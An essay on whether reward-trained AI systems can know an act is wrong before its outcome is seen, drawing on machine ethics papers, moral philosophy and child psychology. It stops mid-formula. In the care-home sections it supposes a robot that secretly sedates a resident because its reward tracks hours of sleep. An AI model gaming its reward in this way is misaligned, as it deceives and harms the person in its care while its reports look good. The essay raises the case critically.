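# Whether learning systems can hold moral knowledge before outcomes are observed

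## What does it mean to know that an act is wrong before its outcome is observed?

Moral foresight is the ability to tell that an act would be wrong before anyone has done it. People routinely use it, as when they know that stealing is wrong without having to watch a theft. In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of training artificial agents, the agent seems to learn after it acts, by adjusting to what follows. This raises the question of whether a system trained this way could know in advance that an act is wrong, or could learn this only after the harm has occurred.

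*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) defines machine ethics as the study of how autonomous systems can achieve ethical behaviour. Knowing beforehand that an act is wrong matters in this field because many of its agents now learn from rewards, and people want to use them in places such as care homes, where letting them learn from wrongs they have already done is rarely acceptable.

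A hypothetical robot hands out medicines in a care home. A resident has refused her sedative and is keeping other residents awake, so a night worker tells the robot to crush the tablet into her yoghurt. Would doing so be wrong, and could the robot know that before she eats?

Care workers face a version of this problem. For *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* (2026), Garratt, Tolton and colleagues interviewed 26 Australian care workers, residents and relatives. They describe workers caught between respecting a resident's choice and protecting her from harm, and cite earlier studies in which staff hid medicine in food. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a robot that reminds a resident to take a medicine, detects that he has not taken it, and must then weigh his autonomy against his wellbeing. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) argues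 that a service robot must consider what a request implies and sometimes "intelligently disobey" it.

Human care staff in England have rules about hiding medicine in food such as yoghurt. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care homes, says a resident with the mental capacity to decide may refuse a medicine even if staff and family think the refusal unwise. Hiding it is likely to be appropriate only if she actively refuses it, lacks the capacity to understand what refusing would lead to, and needs the medicine for her health. Staff must also have tried every less restrictive option first. Under NICE's *Quality statement 6*, part of the national standards of care, nobody should hide a medicine until a "best interests" meeting has taken place, though a quicker discussion is enough in an emergency.

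So the staff are supposed to reach their verdict before they give the resident the drug. Outcomes still play a part in that verdict. Whether she needs the drug is a forecast, and the CQC warns that crushing a slow-release tablet might cause an overdose, which people know from how drugs act in the body. But whether she has capacity and whether she has said no are facts about her now.

Suppose that she does have capacity, and the robot obeys. She sleeps nine hours, wakes up cheerful and never finds out. Every measurement looks good, so a system that learned from them would learn to do the same thing again. Many people would still say that the robot wronged her, and that they could have said so the evening before.

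### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about machine moral knowledge can generalise from the case:

1. A system trained on rewards learns only from what followed acts already done.
2. Moral knowledge has to guide choice, so it has to be there before anything has followed from the act.
3. So what such a system brings to a choice is at best a record of what paid.

Parts of the sceptic's argument appear in technical work. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as a kind of implemented instrumental rationality, in which agents learn efficient means to whatever ends the reward encodes. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which is about agents that follow norms, comes closer to the sceptic's position. It assumes that the agent does not know what state an act will lead to, and infers that the agent cannot know whether the act will violate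 a norm. It makes this assumption for engineering reasons, since expert knowledge about the environment is hard to supply at scale, but the inference supports the sceptic's claim that an act cannot be judged before its outcome is known. The inference holds only if the norm concerns the resulting state, and a norm against deceiving a patient who has refused seems to concern the act.

The argument is not valid as it stands, because steps 1 and 2 could both be true without step 3 showing any lack of moral knowledge. To fill the gap, the sceptic could add that a record of past acts cannot be applied to a new act. Alternatively, the sceptic could add that even if the record can be applied, it is a record of reward rather than wrongness. These two objections are easy to confuse, but they need different answers. The first depends on how far a learner can generalise from some cases to cases it has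 never met, and the second depends on what the reward measures.

### How a system learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, or "state", picks an act, receives a numerical reward and ends up in a new state. Nobody tells the agent which act was correct. It also doesn't need a description of how its environment works because, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it can learn from samples, each consisting of a state, an act, a reward and the next state. The rule by which it picks an act in each state is its policy, and training changes the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on.

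An act can bring a good immediate reward but a bad total. Say the robot gets 1 for a quiet night and −1 for a disturbed one, with γ at 0.9. Suppose the hidden sedative gives one quiet night, but the resident tastes it and the next three nights are disturbed. The total is 1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −1.44. If not sedating her would give a higher total, a well-trained agent doesn't put the sedative in her yoghurt. If she never notices and all four nights are quiet, the total is about 3.44, and the same agent sedates her. An agent's prediction of this total before it acts is called its value estimate, which many algorithms correct by a simple formula as rewards come in. A reward-trained agent can therefore look ahead, but what it predicts is reward.

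The sceptical argument covers two different stages, training and use. During training, the agent tries acts, collects rewards and changes in response. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the usual pipeline, in which engineers then deploy the trained policy to make decisions in real time. In use, the policy picks the act before any reward for it exists, and often no reward ever arrives. Step 1 is about training and step 2 is about use, so a system might satisfy both without contradiction.

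The boundary between the stages is becoming less firm. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want agents that keep learning for as long as they run. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a language model that edited some of its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, without a training run. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But even an agent that never stops learning has to choose each act before it sees the outcome.

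### Where the signal comes from

A reward is only a number, and step 1 leaves out where that number comes from. The robot could learn from at least four sources, which would give it quite different information about the yoghurt.

The robot could learn from measured outcomes. Silver and Sutton favour this because a learner that depends on the opinions of human raters cannot discover anything the raters fail to appreciate. Their health assistant would earn its reward from signals such as the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. But a robot with access to sedatives could increase hours of sleep by drugging the resident. Silver and Sutton partly address this kind of problem by letting users report how satisfied they are and adapting the reward to those reports, but the resident cannot report a deception she doesn't know about.

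The system could instead learn from people's ratings of acts. For example, a nurse might look at the proposal to use the yoghurt and mark it as bad. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" because the rater decides without seeing the consequences. In their example, an expert who grades a cake recipe is prejudging it, while a person who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting an outcome. Both signals come from people, but only the eater's is outcome feedback, a signal computed from what happened after the act.

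A signal that arrives after an act can still be about the obligation the act violated rather than its outcome. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds a "moral judge" that tells the agent, after it violates an obligation, which obligation should have come first. The agent then applies the correction in every later situation with the same morally relevant facts. The correction would be the same if the violation had happened to turn out well.

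The robot can also learn from demonstrations. It watches good nurses and copies them, or works backwards from what they do to the reward that would explain it, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Robot designers use demonstrations partly so that the machine does less dangerous experimenting. But a demonstration doesn't include the reason for an action, so a robot that sees the nurse put the tablet away and come back an hour later has to guess what mattered. A care home's records might not help much. Garratt and colleagues cite findings that between 52% and 99% of recorded refusals had no note of how or why they came about.

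Finally, a machine can encounter a moral rule in text. In pretraining, the first stage of its learning, a language model learns to predict human writing and receives no reward for its acts. That writing can include the CQC's rules, nursing textbooks and stories about people who drugged somebody's drink. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) shows a more direct form of teaching, in which an artificial agent learns norms from instructions in ordinary language. Either way, the machine can encounter the rule against hiding medicine before it has handled any.

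Step 1 is therefore true of a system that learns only from outcome feedback. It is false, or at least needs rewording, for an agent whose reward comes from ratings, even though that agent is also doing reinforcement learning. Real systems learn from more than one source. Language models typically learn from text and then from ratings, and coding models also learn from the results of running their code. Machine ethics researchers most often try to produce ethical behaviour by changing the reward function. Vishwanath and colleagues counted 22 papers in their review that did this, and 8 that changed the policy.

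That practice bears on the complaint about content, because if a designer writes a reward that tracks moral wrongness, a record of which acts were rewarded is also a record of which were right. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, think the natural design is a separate moral reward function, because what is best for an agent by its own standards may be what it morally ought not to do. But then what counts as right depends on the numbers in that function. They discuss a toy problem from earlier work, "Cake or Death", in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical act is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. In one of the two possible worlds killing earns 3 points, and in the other baking earns 1. The agent sensibly asks a companion before acting. Yet Knoks and Slavkovik observe that if the points are the moral standard, killing is right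 in the first world.

### What would count as knowing

On the minimal account of knowledge, a person knows that an act is wrong if the act is wrong, the person believes that it is, and the belief is not true by accident.

The care-home robot can refuse to hide the sedative without knowing that hiding it is wrong. If the resident lacks capacity, urgently needs the sedative and has had her best-interests meeting, the robot's verdict may well be false. If the robot refuses because its gripper has jammed, it has no verdict at all. Its verdict could also be true by luck. Suppose the yoghurt pots used in training happened to be hard to open, so that acts involving yoghurt earned little reward. The robot now gives the act a low value and avoids it. If that low value counts as a belief that the act is wrong, the belief is true only by luck, because the robot would still hide the tablet in soup.

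Whether a machine has beliefs is disputable, so here a belief can be any stored state that represents the act as wrong and can guide the choice. Many philosophers require more for knowledge, for instance that the knower can explain why the act is wrong. Reward-trained agents do badly by that standard because, as Knoks and Slavkovik note, the only justification they can offer is that the act maximised the reward.

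Some reinforcement learning researchers have a different idea of knowledge, which Sutton sums up in lecture slides as "to know is to predict experience". On that view, the robot knows about the sedative whatever it can correctly predict, such as whether she will sleep and whether she will notice. It can know that giving the sedative is wrong only if the wrongness makes a difference to what somebody experiences. If she sleeps and is cheerful, it is hard to see what that difference would be, unless the relevant experience includes other people's disapproval.

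### Three meanings of "before"

How much force the sceptical argument has depends on what "before" means in it. The word can mean:

- before this act's outcome;
- before the learner has itself met any outcome of acts of this kind;
- before any experience of outcomes, one's own or others'.

If "before its outcome is observed" means before the outcome of this particular act, the argument that a learning system cannot know the act is wrong is weak. Suppose the robot has hidden sedatives in residents' food forty times in a simulator, with bad results. When it receives the forty-first order, its value estimate for the act is already low before anyone eats. Similarly, a cook knows from earlier burns that the oil will burn her, without testing it today. If learning from past outcomes ruled out knowledge of the next one, people would know very little about the future. The objection that the robot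 has learned about outcomes rather than wrongness still holds, because its estimate would have been high if the forty residents had slept well and never found out.

The case is less clear when the learner has never met an outcome of this kind of act. A student nurse on her first shift is in that position, but she doesn't need to secretly sedate someone to learn whether she may, because she has rules, teachers and a general idea of what deceiving people is. A robot that learns from ratings, demonstrations or text seems to have something similar. A robot with only outcome feedback has to rely on how closely the act resembles earlier ones, and the resemblance may be the wrong one. To its sensors, a sedative in yoghurt could look very much like the vitamin powder that another resident asked to have stirred in. The word "kind" is also imprecise. Hiding a sedative is a new kind of act for a robot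 that has only hidden laxatives, but a familiar one if the kind is "hiding medicine" or "deceiving a resident". A sceptic can nearly always make an act new by describing it more narrowly, and an opponent can make it familiar by describing it more broadly. The dispute is therefore partly about which similarities between acts matter morally, and whether a system trained on rewards learns to recognise them.

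The argument is strongest when "before" means before any experience of outcomes. Ratings, demonstrations and text then cannot give a machine moral knowledge before outcomes, because they come from people who have seen the results of their own and others' actions. The nurse who marks the yoghurt plan as bad has not seen that plan's outcome, but she has seen many others. Step 1 therefore covers every kind of training signal, and no trained system is "before" experience in this sense.

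It isn't obvious that people can know an act is wrong without prior experience, either. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) quotes Aristotle's remark that no young man of practical wisdom can be found, and concludes that a machine cannot have practical wisdom before it has learned from realistic data. If that is right, a sceptic who denies machines moral knowledge because they must first learn from data would have to deny it to inexperienced people too. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* argues that experience is not enough. A learner that absorbs whatever norms it meets will absorb outdated gender standards and racial stereotypes along with good norms, so the paper concludes that moral norms "must be grounded in more than empirical matters". On that view, part of moral knowledge is a priori, meaning that its justification does not rest on experience, and more data would not supply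 that justification for a person or a machine. Which view is right depends on what makes an act wrong.

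## Does the rightness of an act depend on how it turns out, and can it be known without experience?

Someone who condemns an act beforehand is making a forecast if the act is wrong because of its results, but may not need one if it is wrong because of the sort of act it is. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes an act wrong, and they disagree separately about how people come to know moral truths. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that the right act is the one with the best results, but that we know this principle by intuition rather than from experience.

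### A doctor with three drugs

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, who is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. One of her drugs will give him partial relief. Of two others, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. Holly Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, traces the structure of the case to Donald Regan and reproduces the numbers that Michael Zimmerman later gave it:

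| Option | What Jill's evidence supports | Expected value | Actual value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug A | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | certain partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | certain permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Drug A's expected value is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. Drug A is in fact the cure, but Jill doesn't know it.

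An act is objectively right if it is right in view of all the facts, including how it turns out. By that standard, Jill ought to give drug A. An act is prospectively right if it is right in view of the evidence available at the time of choosing. By that standard, she ought to give drug B, because A would have the higher expected value only if she were more than 93% sure that it was the cure. Most people think a conscientious doctor would give B. Yet Jill knows that giving B is objectively wrong, because one of the other two drugs is certain to do better.

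So Jill can't know in advance which act is objectively right, and seeing the outcome doesn't help much. If she gives John drug B, his skin improves somewhat, as she expected, but she still doesn't know whether A or C would have cured him. Objective rightness depends on how her act compares with the alternatives, and she observes only the outcome of the act she chose. A system that learns from outcome feedback has the same problem unless it tries the alternatives, and here one of them would kill the patient.

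The disagreement about which standard matters predates the case. Broad (1914) contrasted G. E. Moore, who held that an act's rightness depends wholly on its actual results, with Bertrand Russell, who took probable results into account.

Zimmerman uses Jill's case to argue that moral obligation is prospective. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong, and Jill would deliberately give B, so giving B isn't wrong. Holly Smith objects that even if Jill were 99.998% sure that the objective standard is correct, she should still give B, although she would then be almost certain that doing so is wrong. It is hard to see why a conscientious doctor may do what is almost certainly wrong but not what she believes is wrong.

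Holly Smith's other objection matters more here, because it implies that people can be ignorant of prospective rightness too. Harry, another doctor, can leave a patient's tremor alone or prescribe one of two treatments. He has no idea how likely the various results are, but he knows that the worst result has a value of −30 if he does nothing, and −110 and −160 for the treatments, either of which might leave the patient without the use of a hand. A reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value, but doesn't tell him which treatment does. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing, and would therefore knowingly do what is prospectively wrong. By Zimmerman's reasoning, Harry's case would refute the prospective standard just as Jill's refuted the objective one. Smith concludes that this reasoning is faulty. She does not conclude that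 doctors should always minimise the worst possible loss.

Prospective rightness is therefore easier to judge in advance than objective rightness, but sometimes there is too little evidence to judge either.

The prospective standard also allows things other than consequences to count. Zimmerman means it to cover theories on which some kinds of act, such as deception, are bad in themselves. The care-home robot expected a total of about 3.44 from sedating the resident, if she had four quiet nights and never noticed. If deceiving her counted for −10 in itself, the total would be about −6.56 whether or not she found out. The robot could apply that −10 before she ate anything, but someone would first have to know that deception is bad in itself and how bad it is.

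### Verdicts that seem to wait

Some moral verdicts seem to depend on results. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he will blame himself slightly, if at all, though he was just as negligent. Nagel calls it "moral luck" when people judge someone for something that depended partly on factors outside his control. He concludes that one kind of assessment of a choice can be made in advance, but another must wait for the outcome.

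However, one of Nagel's examples supports the view that moral knowledge can come before outcomes. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as she rushes up the stairs, that if the baby has drowned she has done something awful, and that if it hasn't she has merely been careless. She already knows how to judge her act in either case, and lacks only the non-moral fact of whether the baby has drowned. Nagel also thinks that some acts are so bad in themselves, or so risky, that no result could make them all right.

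MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on moral luck list the reply that outcomes matter only as evidence. Nobody can directly observe how reckless a drunk driver was, so people judge by whether he hit someone. This may explain much of how courts and neighbours behave, but it doesn't explain the truck driver's own guilt very well, since he knows exactly how long he put off checking his brakes.

Nagel wrote his paper in reply to Bernard Williams, whose case is more difficult. Williams imagines a version of the painter Gauguin who leaves his family, despite caring about their claims on him, to find out whether he can become a great artist. Williams thinks only success could justify the choice, and Gauguin cannot know whether he will succeed. A rule that great artists may leave would be no use to him beforehand, and a rule that people who are convinced of their greatness may leave would favour the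 deluded. The type of failure also matters. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him painting, he never learns whether he was wrong, but if he paints there for years and the pictures are bad, he was wrong.

Williams's example of Gauguin is probably the best case for the view that some choices can be justified only in retrospect. But Williams mainly asks whether Gauguin can justify the choice to himself, and he allows that even if Gauguin succeeds, the family he abandoned might have no reason to accept that justification. They could have objected on the day he left, before anyone knew whether he would succeed.

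### Outcomes that nobody finishes observing

If all the effects of an act count, its outcome includes far more than the cured rash or drowned baby of the earlier examples. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The two of them, and everybody they delay, then spend the rest of the day in slightly different places than they otherwise would have. If any of those people conceive a child that day, a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly mean a different sperm and so a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do is partly an effect of the help at the crossing.

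Moore suggested that distant effects become negligible, and J. J. C. Smart compared them to the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people affected rises with each generation. We also can't count on the good and bad effects cancelling out. If each effect is an independent step of +1 or −1, the sum's average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 8 after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. The unforeseeable effects, whether good or bad on balance, will usually outweigh the benefit to the old lady. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act has better consequences overall than another.

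In a 2000 paper, James Lenman turned this into an objection to consequentialism, the view that rightness depends only on consequences. In MIT OpenCourseWare's version of his argument, starting the Holocaust changed who was born afterwards, so if consequentialism is true, it is close to impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. It plainly isn't close to impossible, so consequentialism is false. The argument starts from how sure people are of a verdict and infers that the verdict can't rest on a sum nobody could do. A reply also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* objects that what matters and whether anyone can track it are separate questions. That may rescue consequentialism as a theory of what matters, but a person at the kerb still needs to know what to do.

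Greaves replies by judging acts by their expected rather than actual consequences. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might not helping her, and there is no more reason to believe one than the other. If the two are equally probable, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping, so that difference depends on the foreseeable effects.

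This assumes a "principle of indifference", on which people should give possibilities equal probability when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Lenman rejects that principle, and in its general form it leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about a book's colour, the principle makes the probability that it is red a half when the options are "red" and "not red", but much less when the options are all the colours. Greaves thinks this refutes only the unrestricted principle. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown relies on statistics instead, and argues that we have good reason to expect certain patterns of action to turn out better than others.

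Greaves accepts that some cases are harder. Insecticide-treated bednets prevent children from dying of malaria, which affects the size of future populations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and they don't mirror each other as the two dictator stories do. She calls this complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would leave it in doubt whether even helping the old lady across the road is right.

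If moral knowledge required observing an act's whole outcome, nobody would have any, because every moral judgement so far has been made before the whole outcome was known. A sceptic can't use that standard to deny machines moral knowledge without denying it to humans too. Reward-trained agents avoid the problem only because their designers leave most of the future out. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of an immediate one, so for such an agent the effects of an act do fade with time, like Smart's ripples.

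### Moral principles as a priori

Kant thought the worth of a good will does not depend on what it achieves. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tests an act by asking whether its maxim, the principle the person is acting on, could be a law for everyone. His example is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. If everyone short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could borrow money by making them.

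Hiding the sedative looks similar. If carers hid medicine in food whenever a resident refused it, residents would stop trusting the food. This argument relies on a fact about how people react to deceit, but not on a prediction about tonight's yoghurt, so the maxim fails the test even if this resident never finds out. Kant also denied that we get morality from examples, because we would already need a moral standard to tell which examples were good. He did accept that applying the standard takes judgement sharpened by experience.

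W. D. Ross claimed in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that we know several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for wrongs we have done and not harming people. He called these "prima facie" duties because each counts in favour of an act but another can outweigh it. He thought they were self-evident in roughly the way that mathematical axioms are, so that someone who grasps them needs no proof. In his view, grasping them takes maturity and careful thought, and people usually get there by first noticing what is right about particular acts.

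Ross was much less confident about what to do all things considered, and thought we could only ever have probable opinions about it. In the care home, he could be certain that the deception counts against hiding the tablet and that the other residents' sleep counts in favour, but think it only likely that the deception matters more.

In 2004 Christopher Peacocke separated the moral part of such a judgement from the factual part. He argued that every moral principle we know is either a priori or follows from a priori moral principles together with non-moral facts. One can extend the idea to the verdict on the yoghurt:

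- It is wrong to trick a competent adult into taking a drug that she has refused.
- This resident is competent and has refused the drug, and putting it in her yoghurt would trick her.

The nurse has to observe the resident to know the second claim, but she does so before the act and doesn't rely on its results. If Peacocke is right, the first claim ultimately rests on something that requires no observation.

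The usual objection to these views is that they make moral knowledge mysterious. *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, says that no one should believe in a special source of direct moral knowledge called "intuitions", and that too many ethicists hesitate to treat evidence of harm and benefit as evidence for ethics. Peacocke would agree about the special source, since he thinks understanding moral concepts is enough. Disagreement is a harder problem for him and Ross, because people who fully understood the word "wrong" have found it obvious that slavery was permissible.

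### Moral principles as lessons of experience

Adam Smith, in *The theory of moral sentiments* (1759), thought that we first disapprove of particular acts and then generalize from them to moral rules. In his example, someone who saw a horrible murder for the first time would be appalled without having to remember a rule against killing. Other people's reactions also contribute to the rules, he says, because we hear everyone around us say they detest certain acts and resolve never to do anything that would make people feel that way about us.

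Experience in this account means feeling approval or disapproval, rather than recording results. A witness can be appalled by a swindle before learning whether the victim lost any money. But Adam Smith also noticed, in a passage that Nagel quotes, that actual consequences strongly affect how people feel about an act, even though almost everyone agrees in the abstract that they shouldn't. A rule based on those feelings could therefore partly reflect luck.

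John Stuart Mill thinks the experience that matters is experience of results. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he answers the complaint that nobody has time, before acting, to work out how an act will affect the general happiness. He replies that people have had the whole past of the human species to learn what acts tend to lead to. A man tempted to steal does not have to consider for the first time whether theft does harm. Mill compares moral rules to the tables that sailors take to sea with the calculations already done.

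Mill thinks that a convenient lie does damage beyond its immediate effects because it weakens people's trust in what others tell them, and much of human welfare depends on that trust. In the yoghurt case, one cheerful morning is therefore poor evidence about the effects of deception. But he allows exceptions, such as keeping bad news from someone who is dangerously ill. Mill might change his verdict on the sedative if nobody would ever find out, but Kant would not.

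John Dewey, in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), explained how past experience can inform a new choice. He described deliberation as a dramatic rehearsal, in which a person tries out possible acts in imagination and notices her response. The great advantage is that she can take back an imagined act. A care worker deciding whether to hide a tablet in a resident's yoghurt might picture the resident biting on a piece of grit, then looking into the pot and up at her. She can do this even if she has never hidden a tablet, provided she knows something about grit, yoghurt and being lied to. Her rehearsal is only as good as that knowledge, though, and she may not picture the right thing.

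### Can observation test a moral claim?

Mill and Dewey assume that experience can teach people what is right, and Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977) questions this. Harman imagines turning a corner and seeing some young people set fire to a cat. He says you see that this is wrong, without having to infer it. He compares you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton". The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton. The best explanation of why you thought the burning was wrong includes the fire, the cat and your upbringing, but it doesn't seem to need the fact that the act really was wrong. So the physicist's observation is evidence for a theory about protons, but yours is not evidence for a moral principle in the same way.

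Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts often explain things. Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, because if he hadn't been depraved he wouldn't have done it. In the same way, the wrongness of burning the cat helps to explain why you thought it wrong. If the act hadn't been wrong, it wouldn't have involved burning an animal for fun, and you wouldn't have thought it wrong. Harman's supporters can answer that the burning fully explains your thought and the wrongness adds nothing. Sturgeon thinks this answer assumes that there are no moral facts. If we likewise assumed that there were no protons, we could explain the physicist's thought by her training and the vapour.

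McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, points out that Harman thinks people with a moral outlook really do perceive acts as wrong, and that these moral observations can count for or against a moral theory. He and his opponents disagree about whether non-moral observations can do so. Peter Railton, for instance, thinks social unrest is evidence that a society is unjust, and anyone can observe a riot without making a moral judgement.

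This matters for outcome feedback because hours of sleep and heart rate are non-moral observations. If Harman is right, they can't confirm or refute the claim that sedating the resident was wrong, whether they are made before or after the sedation. They might do so if Railton's kind of inference works, but someone would have to explain how her good night's sleep is evidence that sedating her was wrong.

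McGrath has long argued that moral knowledge is less special than philosophers suppose. Phillips (2020), reviewing her book *Moral Knowledge*, quotes her working hypothesis that people can acquire it in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge, which include perception. McGrath (2004), in *Moral knowledge by perception*, argues that if we have any moral knowledge, we get some of it by perceiving. Wodak (2019), in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, disagrees and thinks that inference, or failing that intuition, could explain the same knowledge. Kornblith, in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, agrees with McGrath on the more basic point that ordinary people, including children, know a good deal about right and wrong without sophisticated reflection.

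In the 2025 paper, McGrath discusses what she calls singular moral knowledge, which is knowledge about a particular event. Someone may think that a type of behaviour is harmless, then witness one instance and realise that it is wrong. Suppose a new care worker sees no problem with hiding tablets in food, until she watches a resident find one on her spoon, put the spoon down and refuse to eat with the staff any more. A sceptic can fairly say that the worker's moral knowledge came after the harm. But one instance was enough. The next time someone suggests hiding tablets, she will know in advance that it is wrong, and so will any colleague she tells. It's also possible that the resident's reaction simply made her notice what kind of act it had been all along, and that she learned nothing about consequences from it.

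### Which of these views would make the sceptic right?

Whether the sceptical argument works depends on when each view allows someone to know that an act is wrong:

| View | Before this act's outcome | Before meeting any outcome of such acts oneself | Before any experience of outcomes, including other people's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kant, Ross, Peacocke | Yes | Yes | Yes for basic principles, though applying them takes facts |
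| Adam Smith | Yes | Yes, from people's reactions | Perhaps a first reaction, but not a general rule |
| Mill | Yes | Yes, from what humanity has already learned | No, since the tendencies of acts have to be learned |
| Dewey | Yes | Yes, if familiar experience is enough to imagine the act | No |
| McGrath | Yes | Often, though an event may still correct the belief | Perhaps, if some intuitions are a priori |

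None of these views rules out moral knowledge before this act's outcome is observed. To rule it out, the sceptic would have to insist on objective rightness, and by that standard Jill would lack such knowledge just as any machine would.

The a priori views come closest to making the argument sound. A machine with only outcome data might correctly predict that the resident will sleep well and never notice, and would still lack the principle that makes the act wrong. But the sceptic has to assume that the machine can't get the principle any other way, and a designer could build it in, like the −10 for deception. Kant also thought the moral law bound every rational being, human or not, so to exclude machines on his view, the sceptic would have to argue that they don't reason.

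Mill's view is the most serious challenge to the argument. He holds that people should learn from results, and a reward-trained agent does so. It may have seen too few results, or its reward may measure sleep when it ought to measure happiness, but these are faults in the particular agent rather than in its way of learning. Mill's view is weakest on wrongs that nobody ever discovers. He can say that deception tends to destroy trust, which is true in general but less convincing for a robot that can reliably tell which residents won't notice.

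In Adam Smith's view, moral rules come from approval and disapproval, so whether a machine can learn them depends on its training. A robot that learns from a nurse's ratings has the right material, and it can learn from them before anyone eats the yoghurt and the outcome is known. A robot that learns only from heart rates and hours of sleep has plenty of experience, but none of approval or disapproval.

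## How do people judge acts whose outcomes they have never seen?

Philosophers disagree about where moral knowledge comes from, but most agree that ordinary people can judge an act before seeing its outcome. Psychologists can test this, but familiar acts make poor tests because an adult who says theft is wrong might be working it out or just remembering what her parents told her. So researchers have invented acts, tools and rules that their participants can't have encountered before.

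### Acts with nonsense names

In 1985 the developmental psychologist Judith Smetana asked young children about transgressions with nonsense names. To make up an example, suppose a child hears that somebody at another nursery keeps "dofing". She can't remember a rule against it or anyone getting into trouble for it, so she has to judge it from what the experimenter says. According to Rottman and Kelemen's (2012) summary of the finding, children come to believe that an unfamiliar act is morally wrong if they learn that it makes other children cry.

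The children had to hear about one of the act's outcomes and already know what crying means, but they didn't have to try the act or watch it.

Small children say it is wrong to push people and wrong to wear pyjamas to school. Researchers distinguish these kinds of judgement with a test that Elliot Turiel developed from the 1970s onwards, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. They ask a child who thinks it wrong to push someone off a swing whether it would still be wrong at a school in another country, and whether it would be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it. If she says yes to both, they classify her judgement as moral. They classify a judgement as conventional if the wrongness depends on the place and the principal, as it usually does with pyjamas. Most children draw this distinction by age four.

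Most children still object to the pushing after the principal allows it, which counts against an older theory that young children are rather like reward-trained agents. Lawrence Kohlberg, who taught Turiel, thought that until about the age of six children understand "wrong" as little more than "likely to be punished". Such a child should stop objecting once the principal gives permission. Children usually say they object because the victim is harmed, though perhaps they still expect punishment out of habit.

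Philosophers dispute whether Turiel's test picks out moral judgements. Even if it does, passing it shows only that a child's judgement is about morality. According to the encyclopedia, some researchers wrongly write as though passing also showed the judgement to be true.

Turiel thinks children form these judgements by noticing how acts affect their victims. Rottman and Kelemen find this plausible for antisocial acts that leave someone suffering or unfairly treated, but not for transgressions without tangible consequences. Hiding the sedative could be one of those transgressions, because a child who had learned to judge acts only by whether the victim cried would see nothing wrong with it.

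### "What if everyone did that?"

People sometimes object to an act even when they accept that it will do no harm. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) described an imaginary lakeside town where 20 holidaymakers fish. A new hook catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. He has asked all the others and knows that none of them will, and the town has no rule against it. The researchers asked people whether it was morally acceptable for John to use the hook.

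Some participants read that nobody else in the story was interested in the hook because they already had enough fish. Other participants read that everyone would have liked to use it, but each person had decided against it because they were worried about the fish. John's use of the hook does no harm in either story, yet 76% of participants called it acceptable when nobody else was interested, and only 44% did when everyone was interested. The sample was the 608 people who remained after the researchers dropped nearly four in ten recruits for failing questions about the story.

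Levine and colleagues call this way of judging universalisation. A person asks what would happen if everyone felt free to do the act, and judges it by the answer. The words "felt free" matter. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone may feel free to become one because most people don't want to. In the same way, permission to use the hook is harmless if only John wants it, and ruinous if the other 19 want it too. The researchers put this into a formula:

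P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

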